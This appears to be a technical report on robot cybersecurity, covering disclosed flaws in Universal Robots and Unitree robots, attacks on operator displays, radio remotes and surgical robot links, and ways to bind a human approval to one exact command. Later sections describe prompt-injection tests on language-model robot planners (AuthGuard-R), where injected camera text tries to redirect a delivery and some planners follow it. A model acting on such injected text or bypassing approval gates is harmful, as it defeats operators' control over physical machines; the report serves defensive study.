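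The Dashboard Server in PolyScope 5, the software that runs Universal Robots arms, lets other computers load, start and stop programs on an arm over a network. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) explains that the service passed some of the text it received to the operating system without making it safe first. Anyone who could reach the service could therefore run operating system commands on the controller and take control of it without logging in. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

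The arm is exposed only if the Dashboard Server is on and the attacker can reach it over the network. Universal Robots points out that a company firewall normally blocks connections from the internet. But Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, told SecurityWeek in *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that factory networks are often "flat", so an attacker who gets into one machine can reach the others. She said the attacker would at least gain complete control of one arm, and at worst control a whole fleet and the equipment attached to it.

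Neither Mens nor Universal Robots discusses confirmation, but the attacker could fairly clearly bypass it. If the gate ran on the controller, the attacker could change it. If it ran on a computer between the planner and the controller, the attacker wouldn't need to change it, because commands that start on the controller never pass through it. Universal Robots makes no claim either way about the arm's safety-rated functions.

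Version 5.25.1 fixes the flaw. An early copy of *CVE-2026-8153 Detail* (NVD, 2026), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, listed 5.21.1 as the fixed version. A factory that relied on that copy could have left an arm on version 5.22 and believed it was safe. The record now lists the correct version, as GCVE (2026), a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, shows. The vendor's advisory is the better place to check which version contains the fix.

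Unitree's robots let a nearby phone set up their Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a person could misuse this feature to run commands as root on two four-legged robots, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. The flaw affected all four because they share firmware. On 29 September 2025, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would soon release an update, as reported in Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025).

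Eleven months later, Laflamme disclosed another way to gain root access through Wi-Fi setup on the G1 EDU (CVE-2026-76640). Fixing the first flaw had evidently not made the function safe, since it still processed messages from anyone within Bluetooth range and still ran as root. A safer design would accept setup messages only after someone presses a button on the robot, and would process them in a program with very limited privileges.

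INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the attack as needing neither pairing nor credentials. But according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the first contact needed no pairing, while later steps needed the robot's secret key. Unitree's cloud service gave that key to any customer who requested it, because it checked that the customer's account was valid but not that the customer owned the robot. Since Unitree fixed this in July 2026, an attacker has needed either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. The fix therefore doesn't protect robots whose keys have already leaked.

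Laflamme also showed that one compromised G1 could attack another within Bluetooth range, though he tested this with only two robots in one room. If a hospital's delivery robots had the same weakness and gathered at a charging station every night, the hospital could lose the confirmation step on all of them after an attack on just one.

Shared secrets similarly spread the damage from one robot to others. Piacente (2026), in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad*, reports on an audit of the G1 led by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and notes that fixed keys make a weakness in one unit repeatable on others. The Vision 60's app contained credentials for remote login and Wi-Fi, and INCIBE warned that an attacker could use them to take full control. Each robot should have its own administrator credentials, which the vendor should be able to replace without replacing the robot.

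### Settings that determine when the robot asks

An attacker may be able to bypass confirmation by editing the gate's settings, without changing its program. The settings list which actions require approval. If an attacker removes "open the medicine cabinet" from the list, the gate forwards that command and the tablet shows nothing. An inspector who compares the gate's program with the vendor's original would find no difference.

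Designers often protect programs more carefully than settings, because staff need to change settings. The joint-limit file that Moulard and colleagues describe is an example from robotics. The second attack by DiLuoffo and colleagues worked by changing a settings file without altering the encryption itself.

The hospital can require a signature on the gate's settings and block the gate from starting without a valid one. It can also have the settings list the actions that do *not* need approval, instead of those that do. A deleted or damaged entry then makes the robot request approval too often, which the nurses will notice. An attacker would have to add an entry to skip approval, and the signature should prevent that.

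Neither measure stops someone with root access from replacing the program that checks the signature. A chip called a trusted platform module can help by recording which software the computer loaded when it started. A second computer can then compare that record with the expected one before it accepts any command. This process, called attestation, detects a checking program that was replaced before the last restart, but it may miss one altered in memory since then.

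### Updates that anyone can alter

According to NVD's entry for CVE-2026-1442, an attacker can obtain the key material that protects Unitree's encrypted firmware updates, alter an update and get the robot to accept it as trusted. The flaw appeared to affect every product that Unitree sold as of 26 February 2026.

Encryption was unsuitable for verifying updates because a robot must hold the key to decrypt them. Anyone who extracts that key from one robot can read an update, change it and encrypt it again. With digital signatures, the vendor keeps the private key that signs updates, and the robot holds only the public key that checks the signatures, so someone who extracts the robot's key still can't sign an altered update.

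If an altered update replaced the hospital robot's confirmation step, the change would survive a restart and could remain after the vendor fixed the vulnerability that first let the attacker in. Nobody has demonstrated this against a confirmation step. NVD noted in February that there was no publicly documented way to insert an altered update without the owner's knowledge. OpenCVE's *Unitree UPK files Hard-Coded Key* (2026) gives a severity score of 7.8 and shows that the attacker needs local access and some action by a user. A realistic case would be a technician installing an altered file from an unofficial website.

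NVD lists no version that fixes the flaw. Its list of affected products contains only Go1 and Go2 models, although its description covers everything Unitree sold at the time. An automated inventory check that relies on that list would miss a G1.

A signature on an update proves who made it, not that it is safe, and proves nothing once someone has stolen the signing key. Old releases also keep their valid signatures. If an arm accepted a genuine copy of PolyScope from before version 5.25.1, it would get the Dashboard Server flaw back, so a robot should refuse to install an older version unless an authorised person has a good reason for it.

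### Affected versions and fixes

It is uncertain whether the two G1 EDU flaws have been patched. In late August 2026, The Hacker News could not verify that any firmware version fixed them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it. Owners should install it and ask Unitree to confirm that it covers both CVEs.

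| Flaw | Affected | Access needed | CVSS | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-8153 | PolyScope 5 before 5.25.1, with the Dashboard Server on | Network connection to the service, no login | 9.8 (version 3.1 of the scale), 9.3 (version 4) | PolyScope 5.25.1 | Universal Robots |
| CVE-2025-35027 | Unitree G1 and H1 (firmware 1.4.4 listed), Go2 and B2 (1.1.8 listed) | Bluetooth range | 7.3 (version 3) | Unitree announced an update in September 2025; fixed version unclear | INCIBE, Pandaily |
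| CVE-2026-1442 | All Unitree products on sale as of 26 February 2026 | Local access and an action by a user | 7.8 (version 3.1) | No fixed version named | NVD, OpenCVE |
| CVE-2026-76639 | G1 EDU firmware up to 1.5.2 | Same local network, no login | 8.8 (version 3), 8.7 (version 4) | 1.5.5.0 reportedly; not independently verified | INCIBE, Modern Robotics & A.I. |
| CVE-2026-76640 | G1 EDU firmware up to 1.5.2 | Bluetooth range and, since July 2026, the robot's key or a linked account | 7.5 (version 3), 7.7 (version 4) | Cloud service corrected; firmware as for CVE-2026-76639 | INCIBE, The Hacker News |

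Хакер lists firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 on the first hardware revision as affected by the two newest flaws. Older firmware may also be vulnerable to them, since INCIBE gives no lower limit, and the older Bluetooth flaw may affect it too.

These CVSS scores are a poor guide to which flaw most threatens a confirmation step, because they rate harm to data and computers and would be the same if no robot arm were attached. CVE-2026-1442 scores two points lower than the Dashboard Server flaw because it is harder to exploit, yet an altered update could disable the confirmation step for longer. A hospital should start from a list of its own command paths and check which flaws open one.

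Robot owners may also wait a long time for a fix. In the Robotic Hacking Community's database, 127 of the 255 robot records (about 50%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software.

### Claims that attackers already use these flaws

Commercial security pages contradict one another on whether attackers have exploited the Dashboard Server flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911* (2026) states that they have exploited it "in the wild". But CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported in *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026) on 14 May that it knew of no public exploitation. Positive Technologies last updated its page on 31 May, so its claim could in principle rest on newer evidence. However, OffSeq, another commercial service, found no report of exploitation in data from 30 October and noted that the flaw was absent from CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

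The CVE record contains another CISA rating, "Exploitation: none". This is weak evidence, because CISA assessed it on 8 May, the day the record appeared. GCVE also shows a statistical forecast from October of about a 3% chance of exploitation within 30 days, which is low but higher than the forecast for roughly 87% of known vulnerabilities.

Rescana used the phrase "active exploitation" in a headline about the G1 EDU, but the text beneath it refers to demonstrations by security researchers. The tracking service HOL has entries for two flaws in the robot and did not mark either as known to be exploited when it checked its sources on 11 October (*Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal*, 2026; *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, 2026).

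It seems that researchers have shown these attacks work, but no official record confirms a criminal one. The lack of a confirmed case is less reassuring than it would be for office computers, because few hospitals or factories monitor a robot's internal messages, and staff might well blame a malfunction for an unexplained arm movement.

### Separate networks and a separate gate

Owners can't correct a vendor's software, but they can limit access to it. CISA advises them to put robots behind firewalls and keep them apart from business networks. For arms that can't yet receive the update, Universal Robots recommends switching off the Dashboard Server or restricting access to trusted computers. On the hospital robot's network, such limits would let the tablet and the fleet manager connect to the gate and would stop any outside device from connecting to the motion program or the controller.

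This would have blocked many of the routes above, but not those over Bluetooth, which a Wi-Fi firewall doesn't handle. It also doesn't help when somebody plugs a device into a socket on a robot parked in a corridor. Remote maintenance reopens the network too. CISA recommends a VPN for it but adds that a VPN is only as secure as the devices connected to it, so an infected laptop belonging to the robot's vendor would be inside the firewall.

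Separation also protects the hospital from the robot. The audit that Piacente describes found that the G1 sent status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator, and that an intruder could use the robot to attack the network around it. The auditors recommended isolating such robots from critical networks, restricting their permissions and requiring signed firmware.

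The robot's main computer runs the planner, the camera software and the phone connection, and an attacker could try to exploit any of them. If the confirmation gate runs on a separate small computer with few programs and no Bluetooth, someone who takes over the main computer still can't edit the gate. This protection disappears if both computers accept the same administrator password or install updates from the same account.

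The gate's computer also has to be between the attacker and the motors. On the G1 EDU, Laflamme obtained root access on the computer that drives the motors, and a separate gate earlier in the command chain could not have blocked a command sent from that computer. For a robot built like that, the hospital could have the gate's computer control the cabinet's electric lock instead of the robot's motion. An intruder could still move the arm, which is dangerous in itself, but the drawer would stay shut unless the arm was strong enough to force it open.

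## The operator's terminal, display and link to the robot

A gate that runs on its own computer and is wired to the cabinet's lock opens the drawer whenever a valid approval arrives. It relies on the tablet to show the nurse the right drawer and on the wireless network to send back her answer. An attacker who controls either one can get an unwanted action approved even though the gate works as designed.

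An approval is worth something only if three requirements hold:

- The display shows the robot's real state and the action it is really about to take.
- The decision comes from a person with the authority to make it.
- The decision reaches the gate unaltered, and before the situation on the ward has changed.

Meeting one of these requirements doesn't help much with the others. For example, an encrypted link will still deliver an approval that the nurse gave because the screen showed false information.

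The best experiments in this area are from 2015 to 2019. Vendors have since fixed many of the flaws, but the experiments are still worth knowing because the researchers worked on real machines and recorded what the operator saw or felt.

### A pendant that showed the motors off

The ABB pendant with the false display comes from a 2017 study by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*. They examined an IRB140, a six-jointed arm that works inside a cage, along with its controller and hand-held touchscreen pendant. They took over the controller's main computer through the network without a valid login, and from there replaced the pendant's software with a copy that displayed altered text. The pendant then showed manual mode with the motors off, while the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on.

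In manual mode this arm moves only while the operator holds down a switch on the pendant, so a person who sees "manual, motors off" has good reason to think the arm is safe to approach. In automatic mode the arm runs stored programs without anyone holding the switch, and the attacker could load one.

The controller's cabinet had a keyed mode switch wired to the safety board, so an operator who looked at the key could presumably have noticed that the pendant showed the wrong mode. ABB's YuMi, an arm that works beside people without a cage, had no key, and operators switched its mode in a software panel on the pendant. Quarta and colleagues had no YuMi to test, but they found evidence in its code that software could change the mode without the operator.

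They sorted attacks on industrial robots into five classes and got further with some than with others:

- **Altering the control loop**, the settings that make each joint follow its path. They halved one setting on the real arm, and the tool strayed from a straight line by up to 2 mm, enough to ruin some workpieces.
- **Altering the state the user sees.** They did this with the pendant.
- **Altering the robot's real state** without the operator's knowledge. The evidence is the YuMi's code.
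- **Tampering with the production program.** They gained the access needed to replace it but report no separate trial.
- **Tampering with calibration**, the data that tells the controller where each joint is. They put false values on the controller but didn't start the arm, because it might have destroyed itself. A technician who operated the robot confirmed that the changes would be destructive.

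Of these attacks, the false display comes closest to bypassing a confirmation. Safety standards already required the user to deliberately confirm certain actions, such as restarting a stopped robot. Quarta and colleagues point out that on some robots both the warning and the user's acknowledgement passed through software. They didn't forge an acknowledgement, but someone who controls the pendant's software could probably do so.

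False calibration could also defeat the nurse's approval, even if the tablet itself were not compromised. She would approve "open drawer 2", and the arm would go somewhere else. If the tablet drew the arm's position from the same false data, the picture would look right.

ABB confirmed the flaws and patched or mitigated all of them, although some were hard to remove without breaking the robot's startup process. In 2017, no safety standard for industrial robots explicitly addressed attacks. The 2025 revision of the main standard, ISO 10218, added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety.

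### Knowing who made the decision

The ABB controller had a login system with different permissions for different users. The main computer enforced some permissions, but the pendant alone enforced others, such as access to a particular menu. Anyone who replaced the pendant's software could bypass the permissions that only the pendant enforced. A hospital's gate should therefore check the approver's authority itself rather than rely on the tablet to do it.

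The system also stored passwords in a form that was easy to recover. Quarta and colleagues report that ABB considered this acceptable because the logins were mainly meant to assign roles and prevent mistakes. That is reasonable on an isolated factory network, but once an attacker can reach the controller, such a login is weak evidence of who approved an action. In a survey by the same researchers, 28% of respondents enforced no access rules on their robot's controller. Only 20 people replied, so the figure is rough.

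Radio remote controls for cranes and hoists had a similar weakness. The security company Trend Micro (2019) announced its research on them in January 2019. For *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications*, Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) read technical documents from 17 vendors and tested products from seven.

Some of these remotes accept no commands until the operator enters a passcode or turns a key, and then send a "start" message to the machine. The researchers found that this message contained no proof that anyone had entered the passcode. An attacker could therefore send the same message from another transmitter without the passcode. One vendor gave each operator a personal radio card that unlocked functions according to the operator's skill. The researchers didn't test these cards but warned that someone could steal or clone one.

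One vendor also said that several customers wanted a computer to issue the commands instead of a person pressing buttons. If a hospital automated the approvals on its tablet in the same way to save nurses time, the gate would keep receiving valid approvals that no human had given.

A simpler problem on an ordinary ward is that a nurse may leave a tablet on a trolley, still logged in from the morning, and a visitor may pick it up. The hospital can require a badge or PIN for each cabinet approval, and the gate can verify it. This takes a few seconds each time, and staff who find it annoying may share badges. A shared ward account would be worse, because the log would record that someone approved the opening but not who.

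### Recorded and forged radio commands

All seven remote controls that Andersson and colleagues tested were vulnerable to replay attacks, in which an attacker records a genuine command and sends it again later. Most car keys prevent this with a rolling code, which changes at every press so that the car rejects old codes. One of the industrial products had a rolling code, but its receiver didn't enforce it.

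The researchers could also turn a recorded command into a different one with products from the vendors Juuko and Saga, so that a crane went up when the operator wanted it to go down. They moved full-sized cranes at construction sites, factories and transport businesses. In every case they could switch the machine back on after its operator pressed the emergency stop.

That result is closely related to confirmation, because a person should decide whether to restart a machine after an emergency stop. On the ward, replaying yesterday's approval would have the same effect if the gate accepted it. The message would be unaltered and from the right nurse, but it would be a day old.

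Several vendors have since released fixes. ICS-CERT's *Telecrane F25 Series*, a US government advisory, lists only versions before 00.0A as affected. WaterISAC, which passes security warnings to water utilities, reported that Hetronic's Nova-M has the flaw in versions before r161 and that Hetronic advised updating its transmitters and receivers. WaterISAC's *SHUN HU Technology JUUKO Industrial Radio Remote Control* reports that Juuko's manufacturer released new firmware to protect against replayed and forged commands.

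Installing such a fix is slow because a technician has to reach the receiver, usually at the top of the machine, open its case and attach a cable. Andersson and colleagues found a factory crane whose radio control dated from 2012 and had not been modified since. Some vulnerable units are probably still in service, and other industries have the same problem. In 2025 CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* warned that weak authentication on a radio link between the two ends of a train could let an attacker send brake commands.

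Andersson and colleagues recommend replacing private radio protocols with open standards such as Bluetooth Low Energy. These standards give vendors well-studied encryption, but vendors can still use it badly, as Unitree did in its Bluetooth setup feature.

### Interference with a surgeon's commands

A surgeon at a console sends commands in a continuous stream, whereas a crane operator sends them separately. The Raven II, a two-armed surgical robot built for research, receives about a thousand commands a second. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) placed a computer on the link between console and robot and interfered with the stream while people operated the robot.

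Twenty engineering students aged 19 to 28 did a simplified version of the block-transfer task, a standard exercise for surgeons. They moved three rubber blocks, one at a time, from the left side of a pegboard to the right.

| Interference | Effect |
|---|---|
| Changing the order of commands | The robot skipped late commands and moved jerkily; participants noticed at once |
| Dropping single commands at random | Grasping became difficult at about 55% loss; the robot was almost unusable at 90% |
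| Dropping commands in groups of 100 | The robot remained usable up to about 20% loss, though jerky |
| Delaying commands and feedback | The task took about five times as long on average |
| Altering commands in transit | Four of five participants seemed to notice; all five finished the task |
| Inserting false commands | One message was enough to take control away from the operator |

The fivefold figure for delay is approximate. The published table gives times for only three people, who needed 33 to 65 seconds without delay and 72 to 745 seconds with it. The average increase across all the delays in the table is closer to sevenfold. Most of the delays were well under a second, which would be too short to matter to a nurse who approves one drawer opening. The danger for her is that the network holds her approval for several minutes and delivers it when a patient's child is standing at the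 cabinet.

People coped surprisingly well with altered commands. Even when the researchers completely inverted the robot's arms, participants adapted within a second and a half. Random combinations of changes caused errors, such as dropped blocks and movements outside the permitted area. But the participants knew they might be attacked, and they could watch the robot respond to every movement of their hands. A nurse who approves a single action gets no feedback from the robot until the drawer opens.

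The false commands worked because the Raven II accepted any correctly formed message, whatever its source. Bonaci and colleagues call this almost certainly an oversight, and easy to fix. A flaw in one research platform doesn't show that surgical robots in hospitals have the same flaw. The Raven II's software used the first version of ROS, but engineers starting today could use the security features of ROS 2 to authenticate each sender.

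The experiment included no approval step. If a surgeon's console sends a foot pedal's position in the same stream, an attacker could presumably alter that too and make the robot act as if the surgeon were pressing the pedal.

Bonaci and colleagues also describe an attack in which the surgeon's commands reach the robot intact but the video or touch feedback sent back is false. They expect this attack to be harder to detect, but also harder to carry out because the robot sends so much data. They report no experiment on it, so the ABB pendant remains the better evidence on false displays.

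### Authenticating the link, and what that leaves open

To authenticate the link, the tablet adds a short code to each approval. It calculates the code from the message, a secret key and a number it never reuses. The gate checks the code and rejects any message that somebody has altered, forged or sent before. The next section explains how a signed approval can also specify the exact action.

Encrypting the link takes little computing power. When Bonaci and colleagues encrypted the Raven II's traffic on an ordinary computer, they saw no noticeable extra load on the processor, and memory use rose by about 3,000 kilobytes. They worried that encrypting the video would slow it too much. This is probably less of an obstacle now that encrypted video calls are routine, and an approval contains very little data to encrypt.

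Authentication doesn't stop an attacker on the network from dropping or delaying the nurse's approval, so the gate should also discard any approval that arrives too long after its request. Bonaci and colleagues suggest monitoring the link and raising an alarm when two streams of commands appear or when unusually many commands arrive out of order. Poor Wi-Fi can also disturb the order of messages, so the hospital would have to learn what is normal on its own wards before the alarm was of much use.

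Like DDS security, the code gives little protection against an attacker who is already on the robot's computer. Shah (2019), in *Security Landscape for Robotics*, cites work by Alemzadeh and others on surgical robots, in which an attacker changed commands after the robot's software had checked them but before it carried them out. If an attacker controls the tablet at the other end of the link, the tablet will add a correct code to whatever the attacker approves.

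### Checking the display by another route

Since a compromised terminal can show anything, the operator needs some information that doesn't come through it. The simplest source is a lamp wired directly to the motor power or the safety circuit. On the hospital robot, a switch in the cabinet could light a lamp whenever a drawer is unlocked, whatever the tablet shows.

A lamp shows only one or two facts, though. It can show the nurse that the arm has power, but not that the arm is about to take the wrong patient's antibiotics, and she has to look at it. Quarta and colleagues warn that an operator misled by the display will react too slowly to a sudden movement. They recommend a switch wired to the controller, which the operator must use before any critical change of state. Such a switch doesn't depend on the pendant's software. The section on hardware confirmation covers it along with emergency-stop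 circuits.

A second device can show more detail. The gate could send the request to both the nurse's phone and the tablet, and open the drawer only if she approves on both. Some banks do this for transfers, showing the payee and amount on the customer's phone. The phone must show a full description of the action, based on data from the gate. If it shows only "Approve?", she will still be relying on the tablet's description.

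Like the gate's computer, the phone needs its own administrator account. Even then, with dozens of deliveries a day, some nurses will tap the second screen without reading it. None of the three studies tested a second device, so it is unknown how many false requests it would catch on a real ward.

The hospital could also have a program raise an alarm when the display and the sensors disagree, such as when the tablet shows the arm at rest but the joint sensors detect movement. In the ABB experiment, however, the researchers changed only the words on the screen. The controller still had the correct mode, so a program that compared its data with the sensors would have found no disagreement. To catch that attack, the alarm has to compare the sensors with what the person sees, perhaps through a camera pointed at the screen, or the person has to make the comparison herself using a lamp.

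The alarm should run on a separate computer with its own sensors. Quarta and colleagues found that someone who had taken over the ABB controller could easily bypass the controller's checks on speed and position. The alarm's threshold also matters, because displays always lag slightly behind the robot. If the alarm sounds at every half-second difference, the nurses will soon ignore it, but if it waits ten seconds, the arm may already have opened the drawer.

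## Tying an approval to one exact command

The arm may do something the nurse didn't approve even if the tablet shows her the right request and her answer reaches the gate unaltered. After she taps but before the arm moves, somebody may alter the command, a pharmacist may restock the drawer, or a patient may walk up to the cabinet.

Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks a condition and acts on the result after the condition has changed. The defence is approval binding, which makes an approval valid only for the exact action, robot, state and time that the person approved.

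### The gap between check and use

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for the flaw in language-model agents that handle email, calendars and payments. They reviewed 66 tasks by hand and judged from the order of the steps that 56 were exposed, because a later step relied on information from an earlier one. The 56 tasks were not successful attacks.

They also combined pairs of risky steps into single operations, which cut the average time between the steps from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds. Engineers can't combine a nurse's decision with the arm's movement this way, because she may take a minute to answer. But the gate can repeat the quick checks, such as reading the label on the drawer, just before it releases the lock.

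A command can stay the same while its effect changes. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines agents that use a web browser, where the same click can do something different if the page changes after the agent has chosen a button. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that this flaw is common across ten open-source browser agents. Similarly, "open drawer 2" has a different effect after a pharmacist swaps that drawer's contents with another's.

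### A surgical robot whose commands changed after the check

An early example from robotics, cited by Shah, is *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (2016). Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues experimented on the Raven II, the same research robot that Bonaci and colleagues tested. Its software checks each motor command against fixed limits just before sending it to the hardware. They showed that an attacker already on the robot's computer could change commands after that check, making the arms jump a few millimetres within a few milliseconds.

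The changes took effect while the operator's foot pedal was down. The pedal permits movement in general, so nothing linked the operator's permission to the particular movement the arm made.

Alemzadeh and colleagues then built a detector. A mathematical model of the arm predicts where each command would move it, and the detector raises an alarm if the tip of the instrument would jump more than a millimetre within one or two milliseconds. The model needs about 0.011 milliseconds per command, which is fast enough for a robot that sends one every millisecond. They compared the detector with the robot's own checks in simulated attacks:

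| What the attacker changed | Detector | Correct overall | Unsafe jumps caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's inputs, after they arrived (1,925 runs) | New model | 88.0% | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| | Robot's own checks | 84.6% | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Motor commands, after the safety check (1,361 runs) | New model | 92.0% | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| | Robot's own checks | 90.7% | 81.0% | 4.6% |

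The robot's own checks are worse than these figures indicate, because they detected a jump only after it had happened. The new detector's weakness is false alarms, which it raised in about one in eight of the runs without an unsafe jump. Surgeons would find it hard to accept a robot that stopped at every alarm. The false alarm rate in ordinary surgery may differ, since these runs simulated attacks.

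Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend putting the detector as close to the motors as possible, where an attacker has the least chance to change a command after it is checked. On the Raven II, the detector would run on a small microcontroller that may be too weak for the model, so they suggest a separate trusted hardware module.

The detector only checks whether a movement is dangerously abrupt. A smooth movement to the wrong drawer would pass, so the hospital robot also has to compare each command with what the nurse approved.

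### What the approval has to contain

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) borrow a test from European payment rules, which require the code that authorizes an online payment to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code. They apply the same idea to software agents, where an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs.

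A robot's approval needs more fields than a payment, because a robot acts in a physical place. For the antibiotics, the record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Open the drawer and take out a box |
| Object | One box of antibiotics, barcode ending 4471 |
| Place | Cabinet 3, drawer 2 |
| Limits | One opening, one box, arm speed up to 0.25 metres per second |
| Robot | Delivery robot 4 |
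| State | Robot parked at cabinet 3, nobody within one metre |
| Expiry | 14:32, two minutes after the approval |
| Number used once | 80213 |

The nurse's device signs the whole record with a private key, so the gate's check fails if anyone changes a single character. If the approval instead used a code based on a secret shared by the gate and the tablet, the gate could produce that code itself. A signature that only the nurse's device can make is better evidence when the hospital later asks who approved the opening.

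Every program has to write the record in exactly the same form. If the tablet writes "drawer 2" and the gate expects "drawer 02", the gate will reject a genuine approval. It would be worse if two different actions produced the same record, because an approval for one would then cover the other.

Suppose the nurse approves this record at 14:30 and the command that arrives names cabinet 4. The gate blocks the command because the place doesn't match the record. If a pharmacist instead swaps the contents of drawers 2 and 3 at 14:31, the command still matches the record word for word, so the gate can detect the swap only if a sensor reads the barcode in the drawer.

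If delivery robot 5 receives a copy of the same approval, its gate compares the robot number in the record with the robot's own identity and rejects the approval because they don't match. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) warn in *AuthGuard-R* that this identity must not come from the network, where an attacker could rewrite it, and suggest tying it to a certificate in the device. The check matters most when two robots accept the same commands but one is much stronger.

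A command that arrives at 14:40 is eight minutes late, and the gate rejects it whatever caused the delay. This check requires a clock that an attacker can't set back.

A repeated command may arrive before the approval expires, so the gate also keeps a list of the numbers it has accepted. It should add 80213 to the list before the lock opens. If it waits until the drawer closes, a crash in between leaves the approval usable. The list must survive a restart intact, because restoring an older copy would make a used approval valid again. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend storage that can't revert to an earlier state, or a counter that only goes up.

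Fatmi tested whether Faramesh prevents repeated actions by sending a million copies of one request through 64 parallel workers, and no action ran twice. However, Faramesh recognises duplicates by their content, so it could treat an identical delivery the next day as a repeat unless the policy allows it. Including a new number in each approval avoids this problem.

### How AuthGuard-R enforces a signed mission

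AuthGuard-R, which Chepuri and Srivastava published in September 2026, applies these ideas to robots with language-model planners. Their example is also a hospital robot, which an operator authorizes to carry a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera captures a notice that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The route to Station 103 is physically safe, so a check for only collisions and excessive speed lets the robot go there.

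AuthGuard-R first turns the operator's request into a structured mission, with fields much like those in the nurse's record. A language model may draft the mission, but the operator must confirm it before it takes effect. If "the office" could mean two rooms, the system prompts the operator to choose. The mission is then signed with the operator's key.

Every input to the planner carries a label for its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera or a retrieved document. The label determines which fields that source may change. The planner can use text from the camera as evidence that a station is closed, but that text can't change the destination. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator signs a new mission.

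When the planner proposes an action, a program converts it into a standard form. The authorization gate then checks the signature, the expiry time, whether the mission is still active, the robot's identity, and whether the action is within the mission's scope. A separate safety gate checks whether the action is physically acceptable. Both must accept before the robot may act. For an action *a* in state *s* at time *t*, the rule is:

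Exec(*s*, *a*, *t*) = G_A(*s*, *a*, *t*) ∧ G_S(*s*, *a*)

G_A is the authorization decision, G_S is the safety decision, and ∧ means "and", so a valid signature isn't enough to allow an unsafe movement. If a child walks up to the cabinet after the nurse approves the movement, the safety gate can still block it.

The authorization gate logs each decision. Every entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry's data and the previous hash. If someone alters an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. Someone could still replace the entire log, so the system regularly signs the latest hash or stores it elsewhere.

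A signed mission is broader than the nurse's approval, since it may permit dozens of movements. AuthGuard-R requires more people to approve riskier actions, using a risk score to determine whether an action needs one person, two people, or a set number from a larger group. A hospital could use this to require both a nurse and a pharmacist to approve opening the opioid drawer. The planner can't lower the score by describing the action more mildly, because the score depends on the action's standard form. Each extra approval should name the exact action, so that permission to open one drawer doesn't cover the others.

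### Evidence for AuthGuard-R

Chepuri and Srivastava gave two planners a signed mission along with injected text meant to change it. In half the trials the text came from fixed templates, and in the other half a second model rewrote it in response to the planner's reply.

| Planner | Injected text | Planner followed it | Gate rejected the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
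| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 of 109 |

They also built eleven attacks by hand, including a repeated mission, a mission meant for another robot, and an attempt to avoid multi-person approval. The safety gate alone let all eleven through because the researchers had designed them to be physically safe. With the authorization gate added, the system blocked all eleven and allowed all seven legitimate actions.

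The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers counted a planner as following the injection only when its action changed a field that the mission protects, and the gate checks those same fields. The tests are good evidence that the code implements the design, but they included only seven legitimate actions, so they are weaker evidence about wrongful refusals.

In an early run, the robot was meant to return to base only if a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the mission left out that condition, so the gate accepted an unwanted return. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. A hospital will have the same problem if it forgets to include "nobody within one metre" in its approvals.

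Chepuri and Srivastava also prove several properties, including that an attacker can't reuse a completed mission. The proofs rely on assumptions that an infrastructure attack would try to break: the attacker doesn't have the operator's key, hasn't tampered with the gate, its clock or its list of used missions, and can't bypass the gate to send commands to the controller.

The experiments used symbolic actions, with no ROS 2 system, full simulator or physical robot. Chepuri and Srivastava plan to test the gate in ROS 2 and a simulator. They warn that the robot must not fall back on the planner's raw output if the gate crashes. One of the first tests should be to crash the gate and check that this doesn't happen.

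### Evaluating the action again after approval

In Faramesh (January 2026), the system can permit, deny or defer each request, and it defers those that need a person's approval. When the person approves, the system records the approval as a new fact and runs the same rules on the action again before deciding whether to start it. If the hospital recalls a batch of antibiotics while the nurse is reading the request, the system can still refuse the delivery after she approves it.

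A Faramesh permit can be time-limited and single-use, and an administrator can revoke it before use. If the action starts too late, the system has to evaluate it again. None of Fatmi's 50,000 attempts to run actions under an outdated policy succeeded, though these were software actions on a single computer.

AuthGuard-R also checks the robot's current state before each action. It applies the mission the operator signed, whereas Faramesh applies the latest policy. Applying the latest policy is better for a recall, but it also gives more power to whoever can edit the policy, so the policy needs the same protection as the gate's settings.

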